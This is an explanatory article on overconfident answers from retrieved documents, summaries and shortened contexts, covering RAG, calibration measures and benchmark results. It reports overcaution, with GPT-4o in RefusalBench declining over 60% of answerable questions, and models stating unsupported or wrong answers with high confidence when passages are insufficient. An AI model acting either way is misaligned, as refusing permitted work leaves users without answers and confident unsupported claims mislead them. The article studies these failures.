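# Overconfident answers from summaries, retrieved documents and shortened contexts in language models

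## How language models answer from supplied text

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a large amount of writing, that produces text one small piece at a time. People often ask a model questions about documents that they or their software have given it. The supplied text is everything the model is given for one answer, including the typed question, any documents or summaries, and the earlier turns of the conversation. A model can draw an unsupported conclusion from that text, meaning a statement that does not follow from it, whether or not the statement is true.

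In an invented example, a contractor asks a company's staff assistant how many weeks of parental leave contractors get, and the software finds three passages in the company's files. The first sets out sixteen weeks of paid leave for permanent employees. The second, from the contractor handbook, gives contractors "most family benefits". The third is a memo about a coming review of leave policy. The model replies that contractors are entitled to sixteen weeks of paid parental leave under the company's family benefits policy. But the sixteen weeks are for permanent employees, and the passages don't establish whether contractors' benefits include parental leave. Almost every phrase in the reply has a counterpart in the files, so a quick look at the passages would probably reassure the contractor.

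### Tokens, the context window and parametric knowledge

Models read and write in tokens, which can be characters, parts of words, whole words or punctuation marks. An English token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to the rule of thumb in OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, but the ratio differs between languages and models. To write an answer, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text. Finished sentences aren't checked against the supplied passages unless someone adds a step to do so or the model writes out a check in its reasoning before it answers.

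The context window is the largest amount of text, measured in tokens, that a model can read for one response. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, instructions, documents, tool results, earlier turns and the response itself all count toward it. Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's other recent models have windows of a million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* estimates that 200,000 tokens come to about 500 pages, so a million would be about 2,500. The contractor's three short passages would fit into such a window thousands of times over, so lack of space was not the problem. However, accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, an effect that Anthropic calls context rot.

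Parametric knowledge is what a model learned in training and can use without a document. It is stored in the model's parameters. It excludes anything after a cutoff date (April 30, 2026 for GPT-6 Astra) and anything missing from the training text. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a client's files and yesterday's news as examples of missing information.

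A model can combine parametric knowledge and supplied text in one answer, and the wording doesn't show which part came from which source. To separate the two, van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, asked an older model, gpt-4o-mini, the same questions with and without the paragraph that held the answer. When asked which team represented the AFC at Super Bowl 50, the model answered "Denver Broncos" every time, with or without the paragraph. When asked what AFC stands for, it answered "American Football Conference" with the paragraph. Without it, the model just as consistently gave the Asian Football Confederation, a real organization but the wrong answer. Removing the paragraph made the answers vary only on a third question, about the game's official theme.

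### Retrieval-augmented generation

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection for passages, and the model answers with those passages in its context. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim et al., 2026) divides RAG into an offline phase, which prepares the documents, and a phase that runs for each question.

Before anyone asks a question, software splits the company's documents into chunks. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested maximum chunk sizes of 80 to 140 tokens, roughly 60 to 105 words, and recorded for each size whether the correct answer still appeared in the chunks. A split can fall between a rule and its exception, so that no single chunk contains both. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends splitting at sentence or section boundaries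 and letting neighbouring chunks overlap a little.

Next the software builds an index. For each chunk it computes an embedding, a list of numbers (384 of them in *A Systems-Level Analysis*) chosen so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. Many systems also keep a keyword index, which they use to score each chunk by the terms it shares with the query. Keyword search misses paraphrases, as Tang and colleagues note, but it is often more reliable for names and identifiers. Hybrid systems therefore run both searches and merge the rankings.

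When the contractor's question arrives, the software embeds it in the same way and ranks the chunks by their similarity to it. Sometimes another model then reorders the top results. A paragraph on parental leave for permanent staff ranks near the top because it very closely resembles a question on parental leave for contractors. Some chunk always ranks first, even when no document in the collection contains the answer.

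The software then inserts the best few chunks into the prompt. In *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), it joined the top five in document order and placed them before the question, under the instruction "Based on the following context, answer the question." GPT-5 then generated the answer. The template doesn't say what to do if the context lacks the answer, so its wording encourages the model to answer anyway. In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) argue that developers have been wrong to measure whether passages are relevant, and should instead measure whether they provide sufficient context, meaning enough information for a definite answer.

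In newer systems, the model runs the search itself. It chooses whether to search, writes the queries, reads the results and decides when to stop. This lets it recover from a bad first query, which a single fixed search cannot do, but it can also stop at the wrong time. Grading only the final answer makes the fault hard to locate because, as Tang and colleagues point out, the result is a wrong answer whether the search never found the evidence or the model ignored it.

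### Summaries, shortened histories and what they leave out

Supplied text may be a summary of a report or the result of compaction, in which software replaces a long working history with a shorter version, usually a model-written summary. Some chat interfaces instead drop the oldest turns, a form of truncation, which means cutting text to fit a limit without rewriting the rest. In all these cases, the model answers from the shortened version. If a summary of a contractor handbook left out a sentence excluding parental leave, it would still read smoothly and give no sign of the omission.

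Models are poor at noticing missing text, even when they have the original to compare. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave fourteen models an original text and a copy missing about a tenth of its lines or numbers, and asked them to identify what was missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the two best, scored 69.6 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed items and false reports. When three of the models had to find inserted lines instead, they scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code changes. Marking the gaps with placeholders raised performance by 35.7% on average. This fits the researchers' explanation that a model's attention mechanism works by matching against tokens that are present, and a gap contains no tokens to match.

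Those models date from early 2025 or before, but the asymmetry has persisted since then in at least one field. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had models compare clinical notes with transcripts of the consultations. They measured how reliably a flawed note scored below the intact version, with 0.5 being chance. Across eight designs, the result was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 for omitted ones. In both studies the model had the complete original to compare against, which a model working from a summary alone usually lacks.

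### True, supported, and stated with fitting confidence

The contractor's answer can go wrong in three ways that are easy to run together. An answer is true if it matches the world, and supported if it follows from the supplied text. Its confidence is fitting if it sounds as sure as the evidence warrants. Each property can fail while the other two hold:

- **Truth alone fails.** The handbook on file gives contractors eight weeks, and the model answers that they very probably get eight. The company raised the figure to ten yesterday and has not updated the file.
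- **Support alone fails.** No passage gives a figure for contractors. The model answers "possibly sixteen weeks", a guess from what similar firms do, and sixteen happens to be right.
- **Confidence alone fails.** The current handbook gives contractors sixteen weeks in plain words, and sixteen is right. The model answers that it might be sixteen, though this is very hard to know.

An answer can also be correct in every respect except its confidence. For example, a model may present a figure as certain when its only source is one old memo, even though the figure is still correct.

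Researchers usually call an answer correct or factual if it is true, and faithful if the supplied text supports it. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question-answering systems for businesses, scores correctness and faithfulness separately, since a response can contain the expected answer and add unsupported claims to it. In an example from *HalluLens*, by Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, the user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. The answer is factually true but contradicts the document. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) use the term "leakage" for correct answers that the supplied text does not support, which they attribute to the model's parametric knowledge.

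A grader who looks only at correctness will count leakage as success, but on the next question the same habit may produce a wrong answer, such as "the Asian Football Confederation". Support and truth are also checked differently in practice. Anyone with the passages can check support by reading them, whereas checking truth requires some authority outside the model, as Bang and colleagues observe.

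### Kinds of confidence and how to measure them

"The model was confident" can refer to three different quantities.

Internal probability comes from the computation that produces each token. For a multiple-choice question, it is easy to calculate by rescaling the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token so that they add up to one. Free text is harder because a token's probability is not the probability of an answer, and the same answer can be written with different tokens, such as "sixteen weeks" and "16 weeks". One substitute is to ask the model the same question ten times and use the share of responses that give the most common answer.

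A stated confidence is a number the model writes, such as "80%". *ConfTuner* (2025) emphasises that this number is a string of tokens. Models get no explicit training to make the number match their chance of being right unless someone adds that training.

Expressed certainty is how sure the text sounds to a reader, regardless of the model's internal probabilities. "It appears that" lowers it, while a statement without a hedge leaves it high. The wording may reflect a learned style of communication more than the evidence, a weakness that *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) attributes to stated confidence in general. Readers also interpret hedges differently. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked people for the lowest and highest probability that a hedged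 answer conveyed. In English, the two bounds were 23 percentage points apart on average. Japanese readers thought highly confident phrases conveyed less certainty than readers of the other six languages did.

Calibration is the match between confidence and how often answers are correct. If a model is well calibrated, about four in five of its 80% answers are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its size:

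$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then gives 100 at 60% confidence and gets 60 right, the gaps between its confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, 0.1, where 0 is perfect.

The Brier score skips the bins. It is the average squared difference between each confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better. For four answers:

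| Confidence | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | right (1) | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | wrong (0) | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | right (1) | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | wrong (0) | 0.09 |

The sum is 0.90 and the Brier score is 0.225, only slightly better than the 0.25 a model would get by stating 50% every time. One confident mistake accounts for most of the sum. If an answer has a true chance $q$ of being right and the model states $p$, the expected penalty is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is smallest when $p = q$, so the score also rewards accurate confidence.

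AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how confidence orders the answers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and 0.5 means that confidence does not distinguish between them. The table allows four such pairings, and the right answer has higher confidence in three (the exception is 0.6 against 0.8), so the AUROC is 0.75. A model that gives 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, because its confidence matches its average accuracy but doesn't help a reader decide which answers to distrust.

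These measures give different results for different kinds of confidence. Terranova and colleagues tested 23 small and mid-sized open models and found that on multiple-choice questions, internal probability was the best calibrated and stated numbers were the worst. When they removed the answer options, average token probability and hedged wording were both poorly calibrated, with ECEs of 0.537 and 0.490. Average token probability did worse because, without the options, it tracks how fluent the text is.

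Agreement between repeated answers can also be misleading. Van Buuren removed the supporting paragraph in stages and examined 148 questions whose answers depended on it. With the paragraph gone, accuracy fell to 0.05, but the most common answer still made up 52% of the samples on average. The drop in accuracy largely reflects how van Buuren chose the questions, so the remaining agreement is more informative.

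Retrieved passages can raise a model's stated confidence without adding evidence. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four open models of seven to eight billion parameters on ordinary retrieval and found average expected calibration errors (ECEs) between 0.41 and 0.58. In a controlled test on two of the models, average stated confidence rose when they added two irrelevant passages to the one that contained the answer.

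## What a question requires before it can be answered

Whether supplied text is enough depends on the question as well as the text. One line in a handbook can establish how many weeks of leave contractors get, but not whether every office follows the rule or whether contractors take less leave than permanent staff.

### Sufficient context and entailment

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use "context" to mean the passages a model receives along with a question. They define a context as sufficient if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in it. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a place when the question asks about a birthplace, and it need not be true. A context that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is insufficient.

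An entailment test checks whether a given answer to a question follows from a text. A sufficiency test needs only the question and the text, so software can run it before the model has written anything. A text that entails an answer is sufficient, but a sufficient text may not entail the particular answer being tested. Suppose two people share a name, and a benchmark's official answer concerns one of them while the retrieved page describes the other. The page is sufficient because it contains a plausible answer, but it doesn't entail the official one. Joren and colleagues compared an entailment model's output with human labels on 115 pairs of questions and contexts. The context was sufficient in 94% of the cases that the model classified as entailing the official answer, but the model identified only 73% of the sufficient contexts.

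The paper's examples show how strict the standard is. A passage saying that Bob's mother was born in New York doesn't establish where Bob was born. The context becomes sufficient if it also says that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. A model may combine facts through up to four such steps, or hops, but it may not supply a connection that is missing from the text.

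In another example, the question is which country Ali lives in, and the context is "Ali lives in Paris". This context is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille, Joren and colleagues count it as sufficient, because no train runs from Texas to France. This inference relies on knowledge from outside the text and could be wrong, since a Texan on holiday in France could take the same train. Joren and colleagues call the conclusion "almost certain", so what they call a "definite" answer can fall slightly short of proof.

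### What different questions need

The definition of sufficient context is easy to apply to a question about a fact or a short chain of facts, but harder to apply to a question about a whole collection. Suppose a company has inspection reports from 400 sites, one per site, and a model has read twenty, none of which mentions a certain pump fault. "No site reported the fault" would fit the question and agree with everything in the context, but the context has no information about the other 380 reports. For a question like this, sufficient context has to include some evidence of how much of the collection it covers.

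| Question | Support it needs | What a few relevant reports can establish | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did Leeds last service its pump? | A single fact | The date, if the Leeds report is among them | Whether a newer record exists |
| Who made the pump that failed at Leeds? | A chain of facts | The maker, if one report gives the model number and another document links it to a maker | Everything, if either link is missing |
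| How many sites reported the fault? | Full coverage | A minimum | The total |
| Is it true that no site reported it? | An exhaustive search | That the claim is false, if one report mentions the fault | That the claim is true |
| Do new pumps fail more often than old ones? | Both sides, on the same terms | How some pumps of one type failed | The difference in rates |
| Did the new pump cause the extra failures? | A suitable study design | That failures followed installation | Whether they would have happened anyway |
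| Do technicians find the pump hard to service? | A representative sample | That some of them do | How common the complaint is |

One passage can meet any of these needs if someone has already done the work and written down the result. If an auditor has read all 400 reports and recorded that three mention the fault, a reader can look up the count in that record, but has to trust that the auditor covered every report.

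A trend is a series of counts, so it needs full coverage in every period. If a company scanned only half of its 2024 reports but all of its 2025 reports, an unchanged number of faults will seem to have doubled. A comparison between new and old pumps goes wrong in a similar way when a search for "new pump failures" returns many reports about new pumps and hardly any about old ones.

A causal question can stay open even after the model has read everything. Suppose 13 of 100 sites with the new pump break down, compared with 7 of 100 with the old one, but 80 of the new pumps went to sites that run day and night and only 20 of the old ones did. The two pumps could be equally good. If both had a breakdown rate of 15% at the busy sites and 5% at the quiet ones, the totals would still be 13 and 7. To separate the effect of the pump from that of the workload, the company would have to compare similar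 sites or assign the pumps at random.

### Three reports out of 400

Now suppose that three of the 400 reports mention the fault, and the model reads twenty at random. It misses the fault altogether if all three reports fall among the 380 it hasn't read:

$$\frac{380}{400}\times\frac{379}{399}\times\frac{378}{398}\approx 0.857$$

So about 86% of the time, all twenty reports the model receives are clean. If it then writes that no site reported the fault, that claim is false. Twenty clean reports would not be enough to support the claim even if it were true.

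Reading more reports helps only slowly. The model would have to read 253 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the three that mention the fault, and 394 for a 95% chance of seeing all three, which an exact count requires. Twenty reports that don't mention the fault do support a loose upper limit. If 55 or more reports mentioned it, a random twenty would include at least one of them more than 95% of the time, so the evidence fits any number from zero to about 54.

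A retrieval system, however, ranks reports by similarity, which gives one headed "pump fault" a much better chance of being retrieved than the 5% it would have in a random draw. If each of the three reports independently had a 90% chance of reaching the top twenty, the chance of missing all three would fall from 86% to 0.1%, and the chance of finding all three would be 73%.

But nobody knows that figure of 90% in advance. It depends on wording, and misses tend to occur together. If the engineers at all three sites wrote "unit tripped, restarted by hand", the same mismatch with the query would push all three reports down the ranking, and the system could then do worse than a random draw.

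Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text*, describe such a miss with the question "How many papers apply to the legal domain?" A standard retrieval system ranked one relevant chunk too low because its wording was very different from the question's. Another system, which alternated between reasoning and searching, stopped after finding only part of the evidence. The system that succeeded first filtered for keywords such as "legal" and "law", then loosened and tightened the filter until it had every relevant chunk.

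Ranking also distorts proportions. If the search does find all three fault reports, they make up 15% of the twenty documents retrieved but only 0.75% of the collection. Ranked results are therefore useful for finding a rare report but a poor basis for generalising about the collection. A random sample of twenty would support a rough generalisation, though it would probably miss a rare report.

Better queries can't remove every limit on ranking. If three reports are points in a row on a line and the query can be anywhere on that line, the two outer reports can never be the two nearest to the query, because the middle one is always nearer than one of them. Embeddings have hundreds of dimensions instead of one, which allows many more combinations. Even so, *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) proves that for any fixed number of dimensions, some collections contain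 sets of documents that can never be the top results. The proof covers systems that store one embedding per document and have to return exactly the right set. It rules out a general guarantee from ranking alone, but it doesn't show that a search would fail if it could return twenty reports to find the three it needs.

### When finding nothing justifies a "no"

One good record can show that something exists, but concluding that nothing exists requires a reason to believe that the search covered every place where a record could be. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026), which sets out when a verifier may conclude that a required record is missing, requires that reason to include the scope of the search, the systems that collected the records, how long they keep them, and how much of the material the index or retrieval covers. A single unresolved record that might qualify blocks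 the conclusion. Even a complete search of today's records can't show that a report never arrived, since it may have arrived on time and later been deleted on schedule.

Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, tested whether models notice if a source covers everything a question asks about. In one example, the question is whether any paper in any track of a conference has "calibrated retrieval" in its title. The model gets a list of titles, none containing that phrase. If the list is the official index for the whole conference, the right answer is "no". If the same titles are the top twenty results of a keyword search, or the official index of the main track only, the right answer is "unknown".

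The synthetic part of the test has 2,500 such pairs, with the same question and observed facts in both versions. Without special instructions, the three small models tested often gave an unjustified "no" when the right answer was "unknown": Qwen3.5-9B in 37% of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 41% and Gemma-4-12B in 76%. The hardest cases were partial lists whose incompleteness the model had to infer from the type of source. Across four ways of prompting, the models correctly answered "unknown" on at most 28% of these. On the matching complete lists, they gave the justified "no" at least 82% of the time. They seem to have treated almost any list as complete unless its wording made clear that something was missing.

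Telling the models to be careful mostly reduced one error while increasing the other. An instruction to fall back on "unknown" cut Qwen's unjustified "no" answers from 27% to 13%, but the share of justified "no" answers that Qwen withheld rose from 13% to 31%. On titles from real conference proceedings, Claude Haiku 4.5, given the explicit rule and room to reason, was right on 98% of lists that were complete but too narrow in scope, and on 28% of partial lists. Min and colleagues didn't test the largest models, which may do better.

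### Benchmarks on counting and whole collections

Ordinary retrieval tests reveal little about these problems. In HotpotQA and WikiMultiHopQA, two widely used sets, fewer than 5% of the questions involve aggregation, which means combining evidence from across the collection. Some newer tests include more varied questions. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) uses 500 questions of ten types about a company archive of roughly 512,000 documents. They include questions about completeness and 20 questions whose answers are not in the archive.

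Zhu and colleagues built AGGBench, a benchmark made up entirely of aggregation questions. They wrote 362 questions about 45 research papers, then added unrelated documents until only about 1% of the 16,294 chunks held relevant evidence. With GPT-4o-mini as the model, ordinary retrieval found 0.8% of the relevant chunks, and the best existing alternative found 9.2%. Their method filters the collection repeatedly and saves what it removes, so that it can restore material if it has cut too much. It found 21.1% with GPT-4o-mini and 49.0% with the newer Gemini 3 Flash.

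The counts were less bad than the coverage. Ordinary retrieval was off by 2.3 items on average, while the method that found over twenty times as much evidence was off by 3.2. This is probably because more than half of the true counts are five or lower, so a low guess is often close.

In *Towards Global Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote over 13,000 questions that ask models to count, sort or find extremes across more than 2,000 résumés, and 42.6% of the questions need more than twenty documents. The best existing system scored 1.51 out of 100 on F1, which combines precision and recall. Luo and colleagues traced the failures to splitting documents into chunks, which separated values from the things they described, to irrelevant documents crowding the context, and to the models' arithmetic mistakes. Their system retrieves whole documents, has a model discard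 the irrelevant ones, and uses ordinary code to count and sort. It scored 6.63 with Qwen2.5-14B, a small model from 2024.

Another way to get full coverage is to read everything. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CorpusQA*, compared this with retrieval on 1,316 questions about company finances, universities and real estate. A typical question is which universities have a graduation rate above 90% and fewer than 5,000 undergraduates. The researchers extracted the figures into a table and computed the right answers with database queries, but gave the models only the original documents. The comparison below also includes a memory agent, which reads the collection piece by piece, updates notes of a fixed size, and answers from the notes alone. All three approaches use Gemini 2.5 Pro.

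| Size of collection, in tokens | Reading everything at once | Memory agent | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | 80.2% | 67.6% | 55.9% |
| 1 million | 50.7% | 45.0% | 17.4% |
| 4 million | too long | 22.1% | 2.4% |
| 10 million | too long | 11.1% | 1.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and a current model would probably read a million tokens more accurately. But a better model can't fix one cause of the low retrieval scores. In most runs on the two largest sizes, the system retrieved fewer chunks than there were documents, so it could not have seen every company or university. A human expert given 90 minutes per question also struggled, answering nine of twelve correctly at the smallest size, six of twelve at a million tokens, and none beyond that.

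Putting all the text in the context window ensures that nothing is missing, but the model still has to do the counting. In *Oolong*, Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) gave models long lists of short texts, such as messages or reviews, and asked which category was most common or how the mix changed after a certain date. They also used transcripts of a Dungeons & Dragons show, for which fans had recorded every dice roll and spell by hand. Most models scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens. To find out why, the researchers wrote the correct category beside each short text, so that the models only had to find and count the relevant ones. Scores rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points, so the main difficulty was keeping track of many items rather than classifying each one.

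Retrieval didn't help here either. When GPT-5 searched the show's transcripts in up to five steps instead of reading them whole, its score dropped by 16 points with one episode and by 18 with two. Scores on the lists also depend on how often a model attempts an answer. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions and got 44.5% of those right, while the later GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% and got 52.8% of those right. GPT-5.2 ranked lower because the benchmark gives no credit for declining.

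A model can't read everything on the open web, and there is no list of what it hasn't read. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) contains 900 prompts for agents that search over many steps. Most of them require a complete list, such as every country with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%. The agent has to decide when to stop searching, so it has to distinguish an item it hasn't found yet from one that doesn't exist.

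The best system, Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent, returned exactly the right answer 66% of the time. It found every correct item but added wrong ones in 10% of cases, found only some of the correct items in 14%, and found none in 10%. Its average F1 was 81.9, much higher than 66 because a list missing one country still gets most of the marks. A reader usually can't tell which kind of list they have received. These systems date from around the end of 2025, and agents have improved since.

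### Noticing what is missing

A model could correct for poor coverage if it noticed the gaps. AbsenceBench (2025) suggests that models often miss them, even when they can compare the shortened text with the original. Code changes were the hardest material, with a top score of 40.0 out of 100. Mixtral-8x7B, which finds a planted sentence in a text of the same length every time, scored 14.7 across the benchmark. Extra reasoning raised scores by 7.9% on average, but it used about 8,000 more tokens, nearly three times the length of the original document. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that isolated gaps interrupt a model more often as it tries to reproduce the missing text. If so, a single exception dropped from a long policy would be especially hard for a model to notice.

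Later work suggests that stronger models may have become more willing to name omissions without becoming better at finding them. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed sets of acceptable answers with some members missing or wrong ones added. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters caught the wrong additions six to seven times as readily as the omissions. When two members were missing, these models recovered them only 10–15% of the time, even though they suggested about one missing member per set when nothing was missing. For a frontier model, the ratio was only about 1.5, but on sets whose members were all known, its rate of detecting omissions was statistically indistinguishable from its rate of false alarms.

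The clinical-notes study by Fox and colleagues (2026) supports the same conclusion and offers a partial remedy. Two model judges, told to check for completeness and answer yes or no, flagged 40–42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the intact ones. Rewording the prompt, taking several votes and optimising the prompt automatically changed how often the judges flagged notes, but didn't make the flags much more informative. Detection improved when the open question "is anything missing?" was replaced with a series of closed ones, in which the system lists the facts in the consultation transcript and then checks whether each is in the note. One version caught 24.6% of the flawed notes with 2.7% false alarms, and another caught 36.9% with 6.2%. Both still missed most omissions, particularly when the note repeated the removed fact elsewhere.

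The remedy replaces a search for gaps with checks against a list of things that should be present, and that list needs a source. Fox and colleagues had the full transcript as that source. A model with twenty retrieved inspection reports cannot list the other 380 unless someone also gives it a register of the 400 sites. With the register, it could at least list for the reader the sites whose reports it was not given.

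## Answering when retrieved passages are insufficient

A model that has only 20 of 400 inspection reports can respond well to a question about all 400 by saying that it can't tell. The same is true when a search for a simple fact finds passages on the right topic but not the fact itself. Rashtchian and Juan give the example of a question about which laboratory housed the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining that a 404 error means a server can't find a page is very relevant but doesn't mention a laboratory. The model can decline to answer, answer from its parametric knowledge, or guess.

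### Results split by sufficiency

Joren and colleagues used three sets of questions to measure how models respond when retrieved passages are insufficient. FreshQA contains questions about facts that change over time, each linked to web pages that people chose because they support the answer. The researchers used its 452 questions without a false premise. They also sampled 500 questions from Musique, each made by combining two to four simple questions and supplied with twenty text snippets, and 500 from HotpotQA, for which they retrieved five Wikipedia snippets per question.

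Gemini 1.5 Pro then read each question with its passages, worked through the steps needed to reach an answer, and labelled the context sufficient or insufficient. It labelled 93% of the 115 human-labelled pairs correctly. It rated 77.4% of the FreshQA contexts as sufficient, but fewer than half of those in Musique and HotpotQA.

Truncation explained little of this. The researchers kept at most the first 2,000, 6,000 or 10,000 tokens of each context. The share of sufficient contexts rose modestly between 2,000 and 6,000 tokens and hardly at all after that, so they used 6,000 for the rest of the study. Finding most of the missing facts would evidently have required different passages rather than a little more of the same text.

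Four models answered the questions with instructions to use only the search results. Another model compared each response with the official answer and marked it as correct, wrong or an abstention. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | FreshQA, sufficient | FreshQA, insufficient | Musique, sufficient | Musique, insufficient | HotpotQA, sufficient | HotpotQA, insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
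| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1 | 41.2 | 83.4 | 49.5 | 67.5 | 49.4 |
| GPT-4o | 89.1 | 44.1 | 83.4 | 61.4 | 71.9 | 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1 | 33.3 | 74.0 | 40.4 | 66.7 | 38.3 |
| Gemma 27B | 27.5 | 6.9 | 23.3 | 10.1 | 64.1 | 37.9 |

Every model did better with sufficient context, but when they still failed, they usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining. On the 52 human-labelled examples with insufficient context, the same four models abstained 50% to 62% of the time. The share they answered wrongly ranged from 15.4% for GPT-4o to 40.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

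Adding passages also made models decline to answer less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. GPT-4o's abstention rate fell from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context may make a model more confident.

The drop in abstentions is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it looks. Gemini declined 100% of the FreshQA questions without context, which is sensible for questions about current facts. Most of the added contexts then supplied the answer. A model that declined only when the context was insufficient would have declined 22.6% of the time, not far from Gemini's 18.6%. Wrong answers on insufficient contexts are better evidence of overconfidence, because the model had a clear reason to decline.

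Rashtchian and Juan report such a result for Gemma, a smaller open model. It gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. The second figure seems to cover only the questions whose context was insufficient, which may be harder than the rest. But their difficulty can't explain the whole increase. Even if every no-context error had been on those questions, the no-context error rate for them would be at most 45%, the figure for FreshQA, where insufficient contexts were rarest.

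### Right answers from insufficient passages

The three larger models still correctly answered roughly 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. Joren and colleagues found several explanations. A guess has a 50% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and a question about which of two bands has more members isn't much harder to guess. Some questions were ambiguous, and the model happened to choose the intended reading. In other cases, the model could answer from its training, as GPT-4o did for 48% of HotpotQA questions when it had no passages.

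A model can also combine the passages with its parametric knowledge. For example, one question is about the role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in a television series. The context lists the film's actresses but not their television roles, so a model that learned those roles in training can answer the question. The automatic rater also made mistakes, but at its measured accuracy these would account for only a minority of the correct answers.

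A model that declines whenever the context is insufficient can lose many correct answers. About 56 of every 100 HotpotQA contexts in the study were insufficient, and GPT-4o answered 59.5% of those questions correctly. If it had declined them all, it would have avoided at most 23 wrong answers per 100 questions but lost about 33 correct ones, reducing its correct answers from about 65 to 32.

The same rule does much better on the human-labelled examples. Gemini 1.5 Pro was right on only 9.6% of those with insufficient context, so per 100 questions it would lose about four correct answers and avoid 18 wrong ones by following the rule. The researchers chose these examples from other benchmarks to be difficult. How many correct answers are lost therefore depends on how much a model already knows about a subject and how easy the answers are to guess.

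Whether to answer also depends on what the answer is for. The calculation counts every correct answer as a success, whether or not the passages support it. That is reasonable for trivia, but a contractor who asks what the company's files say about parental leave needs an answer that the files support. Joren and colleagues were aiming for correct answers, so they combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence rather than withholding every answer labeled as having insufficient context.

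### Later models and harder tests

All of the models in that study date from 2024. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested over 30 models, the newest from 2025. It started with 100 answerable questions that came with a single document and 100 that came with several. Four models then rewrote the questions or documents to introduce a defect, such as an ambiguity, a contradiction or a missing fact. Mild changes left a question answerable, while stronger ones did not. This produced about 1,500 single-document test cases and about 1,500 multi-document ones. The tested models had to either answer or decline and give a code for the reason.

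With one document, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, gave the right reason for declining to answer in 73.0% of the cases where it should have declined. With several documents, its rate fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 47.4%.

Models got credit only when they declined for the right reason, so these figures don't measure how often they declined. One type of defective question asks for more than the text can provide, such as a city's average income when the document gives only two people's salaries. With a single document, models declined about 94% of these questions but gave the expected reason code only 7.6% of the time. They usually reported missing information instead, which would hardly mislead a reader.

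More worryingly, when the rewriting had removed a fact that the answer needed, models still answered in an average of 11.5% of single-document cases and 56.9% of multi-document cases. The multi-document figure is closer to ordinary use because real retrieval systems usually supply several passages, although gaps made deliberately with a model may differ from those that a search leaves.

Models that were better at declining unanswerable cases generally declined more answerable ones too (the two error rates had a correlation of −0.78). GPT-4o, for example, failed to decline only 4.3% of the single-document cases that it should have declined, but it also declined over 60% of the answerable ones. Stated confidence was little help in telling good answers from bad, since models gave the highest confidence level in over 73% of responses while their accuracy was between 40% and 69%.

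*When Confidence Fails* (August 2026) also found that models abstained too rarely, this time on clinical questions. Researchers removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions and offered "insufficient information" as a choice. Even the better models chose it in fewer than 40% of cases. However, removing an option doesn't remove any facts about the patient, so "insufficient information" is an odd description of the problem. A model that picked the closest remaining diagnosis may have been following the usual rules of such tests.

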